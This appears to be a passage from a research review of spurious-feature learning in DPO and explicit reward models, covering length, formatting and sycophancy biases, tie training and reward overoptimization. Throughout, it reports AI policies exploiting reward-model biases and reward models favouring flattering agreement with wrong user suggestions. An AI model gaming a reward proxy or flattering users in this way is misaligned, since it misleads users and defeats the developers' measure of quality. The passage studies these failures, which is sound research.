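In the first row, length gets no weight even if correct responses are nearly always longer, because length doesn't help predict the label once correctness is known. It gets weight in the second row because the judge favours long answers, and in the third because it is a proxy for a quality that the features don't measure.

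Even in the first case, a reward model can put weight on length if training stops early. The first gradient step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. If the correct response is longer in 90 per cent of pairs, that average is 0.60 for correctness and 0.48 for length. The first step therefore raises the weight on length almost as much as the weight on correctness, and only further training removes the weight on length.

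Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, reach a more pessimistic result. Using an approximation that holds for small margins, they prove that spurious features generally keep a non-zero weight at the optimum if they differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if they correlate with core features. Both conditions hold in the first row when correct responses tend to be longer, yet there the two effects cancel exactly. The result therefore has an important exception when labels depend only on core features the model can represent. Otherwise, their main practical conclusion stands, that more pairs from the same source will not remove the weight on length, because the best fit includes that weight.

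*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear reward model to preferences from a Gemma model that judged responses with Claude's constitution as its guide. The reward model's features are the items of a written rubric. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The paper proposes constraining the signs so that no undesirable behaviour can have a positive weight.

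### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. Developers label one of the two as chosen at random and train on it like any other pair. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the spurious weights is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features and $m$ the margin that the policy currently gives the tie. If the policy is indifferent between the two responses, the gradient is zero. If it prefers the longer one, the step lowers the weight on length. The core features are equal, so the tie does not push on their weights directly.

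In the last row of the table, adding as many ties as ordinary pairs cuts the weight on length from 0.90 to 0.35, while the weight on correctness falls only from 1.30 to 1.13. The length weight stays above zero because the ordinary pairs still reward length. Nothing in this calculation is specific to DPO, so the same random labels would have the same effect on a linear reward model.

To test ties on a language model, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues trained one with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel. Other attributes, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in the training data. The model trained with ordinary DPO chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on data similar to the training data, but 64 per cent when the researchers reversed those correlations. With ties, accuracy rose to 87 per cent on the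 reversed data and did not change on the similar data.

*Selective Tie Learning* tests a simple rule for choosing ties. Because the gradient grows with the margin, the rule picks the ties on which a model already trained with DPO has the strongest preference. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 500 ties, this gave 92.1 per cent accuracy on hotels under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6 per cent for randomly selected ties. In a second task, the safe response was always the better one and usually contained more of a certain emoji. When the emoji pattern was reversed, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with the rule and 59.3 per cent with random selection.

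The hotel task resembles the third row of the table as well as the second. A hotel's quality in *Selective Tie Learning* includes a random term, and attributes that correlate with quality can carry information about that term. The study also trained a "neural reward model", a small network that scores artificial feature vectors, and selected ties again beat random ones, by about 7.5 points at 500 ties. Neither paper on ties tested an explicit reward model built from a language model.

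Tie training requires someone to judge that two responses are equally good. According to the discussion under the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the method cannot improve on that judgement. It can still stop a model from relying on cruder signs of quality.

### Biases measured in explicit reward models

Early work found that reward models favoured long answers, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that the best ones no longer do. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. An older model built on the DeBERTa network could not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one when their lengths were similar, but usually preferred the padded correct answer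 to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for length.

Other biases remained. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt. To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers a reward model had ranked correctly and added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the model then scored that suggestion highest.

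| Reward model | User's suggestion is wrong | User's suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The three Skywork models had the same reward-model training, so the differences among them come from the language models they were built on. The preference data therefore does not fully determine how strongly a reward model relies on a feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a set of prompts that contained a misconception and compared 64 agreeing responses with 64 correcting responses for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on a significant portion of the prompts.

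Reward models can also favour certain formatting. *BA-DPO* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that lists, markdown and emoji influence preference-trained models, and that correcting a reward model for length alone does not remove its preference for certain formats. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style biases, including length and number of paragraphs.

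Curci and colleagues concluded that DPO learns patterns typical of the models that generated the responses, and Fein and colleagues found a similar but weak effect in reward models. Fein's group measured how typical a response was of one language model compared with others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

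Fein and colleagues also tested whether each bias lay along one direction in the reward model's activations. They took the difference between average activations with and without a property, such as padding, and removed that direction before the final layer computed the score. This reduced the biases related to length, doubt and answer position, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, by less than one point. For sycophancy, removing the direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without making the model worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with right ones. Some of an explicit reward model's biases are thus concentrated in a direction that researchers can remove, while others are mixed with useful signals.

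### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

SAE studies have identified features that affect the scores of explicit reward models. *SAFER* (2025) runs a reward model on safety-related pairs, decomposes the model's activations with an SAE and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. It then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. *SteerRM* (2026) writes pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores responses, without retraining it.

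Two other studies build reward models out of SAE features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a pretrained SAE inside the reward model so that each score depends on a small number of labelled features. *SparseRM* (2025) uses SAE features to find directions related to preference, then trains a single layer on them to predict the score. These designs show that a few features can be enough to predict preferences, but they impose the sparsity, so they don't show that an ordinary reward model relies on equally few.

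Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, applied SAEs to trained policies instead. They used PPO to train small models to write positive film reviews, and DPO to train models on dialogue preferences and on a dataset that rewards toxicity. The PPO reward came from a list of words with sentiment scores, so there was no learned reward model to compare with DPO. They also used the two methods on different tasks, so differences between the resulting features could come from the data.

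### Length under DPO

DPO can make answers much longer even when the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the model's answers became almost twice as long as before DPO. GPT-4 rated the model highest at about that point, and longer training did not help.

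Their remedy adds $\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This gives less weight to pairs whose chosen response is longer. The reward shaping that Bhalla and colleagues used against refusals and formatting also works by changing the pair weights. The regularised model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, and its answers were little more than half as long.

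Park and colleagues found little correlation between the implicit reward and length on the dataset's own responses. On responses that the trained policy wrote, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward. They conclude that the length bias appears on text unlike the training data, as it does with explicit reward models in RLHF.

Part of that correlation, however, arises because DPO's reward sums log-ratios over the tokens in an answer. When a policy samples a token, the expected log-ratio to the reference model is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. If it averages 0.05 per token, a typical 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 5 and a 200-token answer has 10, even if training never favoured length. An explicit reward model instead computes one score for the complete response. The growth in answer length is therefore better evidence of a length bias than the correlation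 is.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the labels. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent and improved performance. Labels can also affect length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO produced answers about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o labelled the pairs than when the larger model's response was always labelled as better. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's preference for long answers caused the difference.

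Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that length explained more of the implicit reward for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. Length also explained more when a higher beta held the policy closer to the reference model. Both results fit the two-feature example, in which length gains weight when a model represents quality poorly or has moved only a little from its starting point.

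### From a biased reward to a biased policy

Optimisation can turn a mild bias in the reward into an extreme bias in the policy, as in the earlier example of bulleted lists. With the weights in the second row of the table, the reward model predicts that a judge will prefer the longer of two equally correct answers 71 per cent of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.896/0.1}$, or about 7,800. In the log-linear model, DPO and RLHF amplify the bias equally if both reach the optimum.

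In RLHF, the bias reaches the policy only in the second stage, so developers can first measure the bias, correct the reward model and decide how far to optimise the policy against that model. In DPO, the bias enters the policy as soon as training starts. Developers can stop DPO early, but the policy then also stops learning about quality.

The second stage brings a risk of its own, because the policy can find responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting one reward model, the gold standard, play the part of the human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised against the second and tracked the gold-standard score. For reinforcement learning, the score followed

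$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, true quality peaks when $d$ reaches 2.7 and is back at its starting level when $d$ reaches 7.4.

DPO has a similar peak without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia on Reddit summaries at seven values of beta, and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. Win rates rose and then fell as policies moved away from the reference model. With a low beta, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the data. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted them well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$. The length penalty of Park and colleagues did not remove the decline, so exploiting length cannot be its only cause.

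Correcting one bias in a reward can also shift the policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

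Lamparth and colleagues argue that substitution can also happen with implicit rewards, but their training experiment covers only an explicit reward. Bhalla and colleagues found that suppressing one formatting attribute during DPO also reduced other kinds of formatting, the opposite of substitution. The two studies tracked different features, so they do not show that DPO and reward-model training differ in this respect.

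### Comparisons on the same pairs

Lin et al., Razin et al., Shi et al. and Swamy et al. each trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same pairs from the same starting models. They mainly compared how accurately the two kinds of model rank responses, but models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. For example, if the correct answers in a test set are usually longer, a model that relies on length can be as accurate as one that recognises correctness. The rewording and translation tests in Razin et al. come closest to isolating a feature, but they do not vary length, formatting or agreement with the user separately.

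The training settings did not always match either. Lin and colleagues trained their explicit models for one epoch and the DPO models for two epochs at a fifth of the learning rate. These are reasonable settings for each method, but the amount of training affects how much weight a spurious feature gets, as the two-feature example shows.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted spurious features in 10 or 90 per cent of the training examples and compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning and KTO, another preference method, but not with an explicit reward model. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained both reward models and DPO policies on shortened responses. Keeping only the first 40 or 50 per cent of each response hardly affected the DPO-trained models, so the first half appears to contain most of what DPO learns from. This could be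 an early sign of quality or just a characteristic opening.

No published study appears to have trained an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on the same pairs and then measured how each responds when one feature changes. Researchers could do this by padding an answer, adding headings or inserting the user's opinion, and recording how much each reward changes relative to its overall spread. To compare the final policies, they would also need to train a policy against the explicit model with reinforcement learning, stopping at the same KL divergence from the reference model as the DPO policy. Otherwise, the policies could differ in length or flattery only because one had moved further from the reference model.
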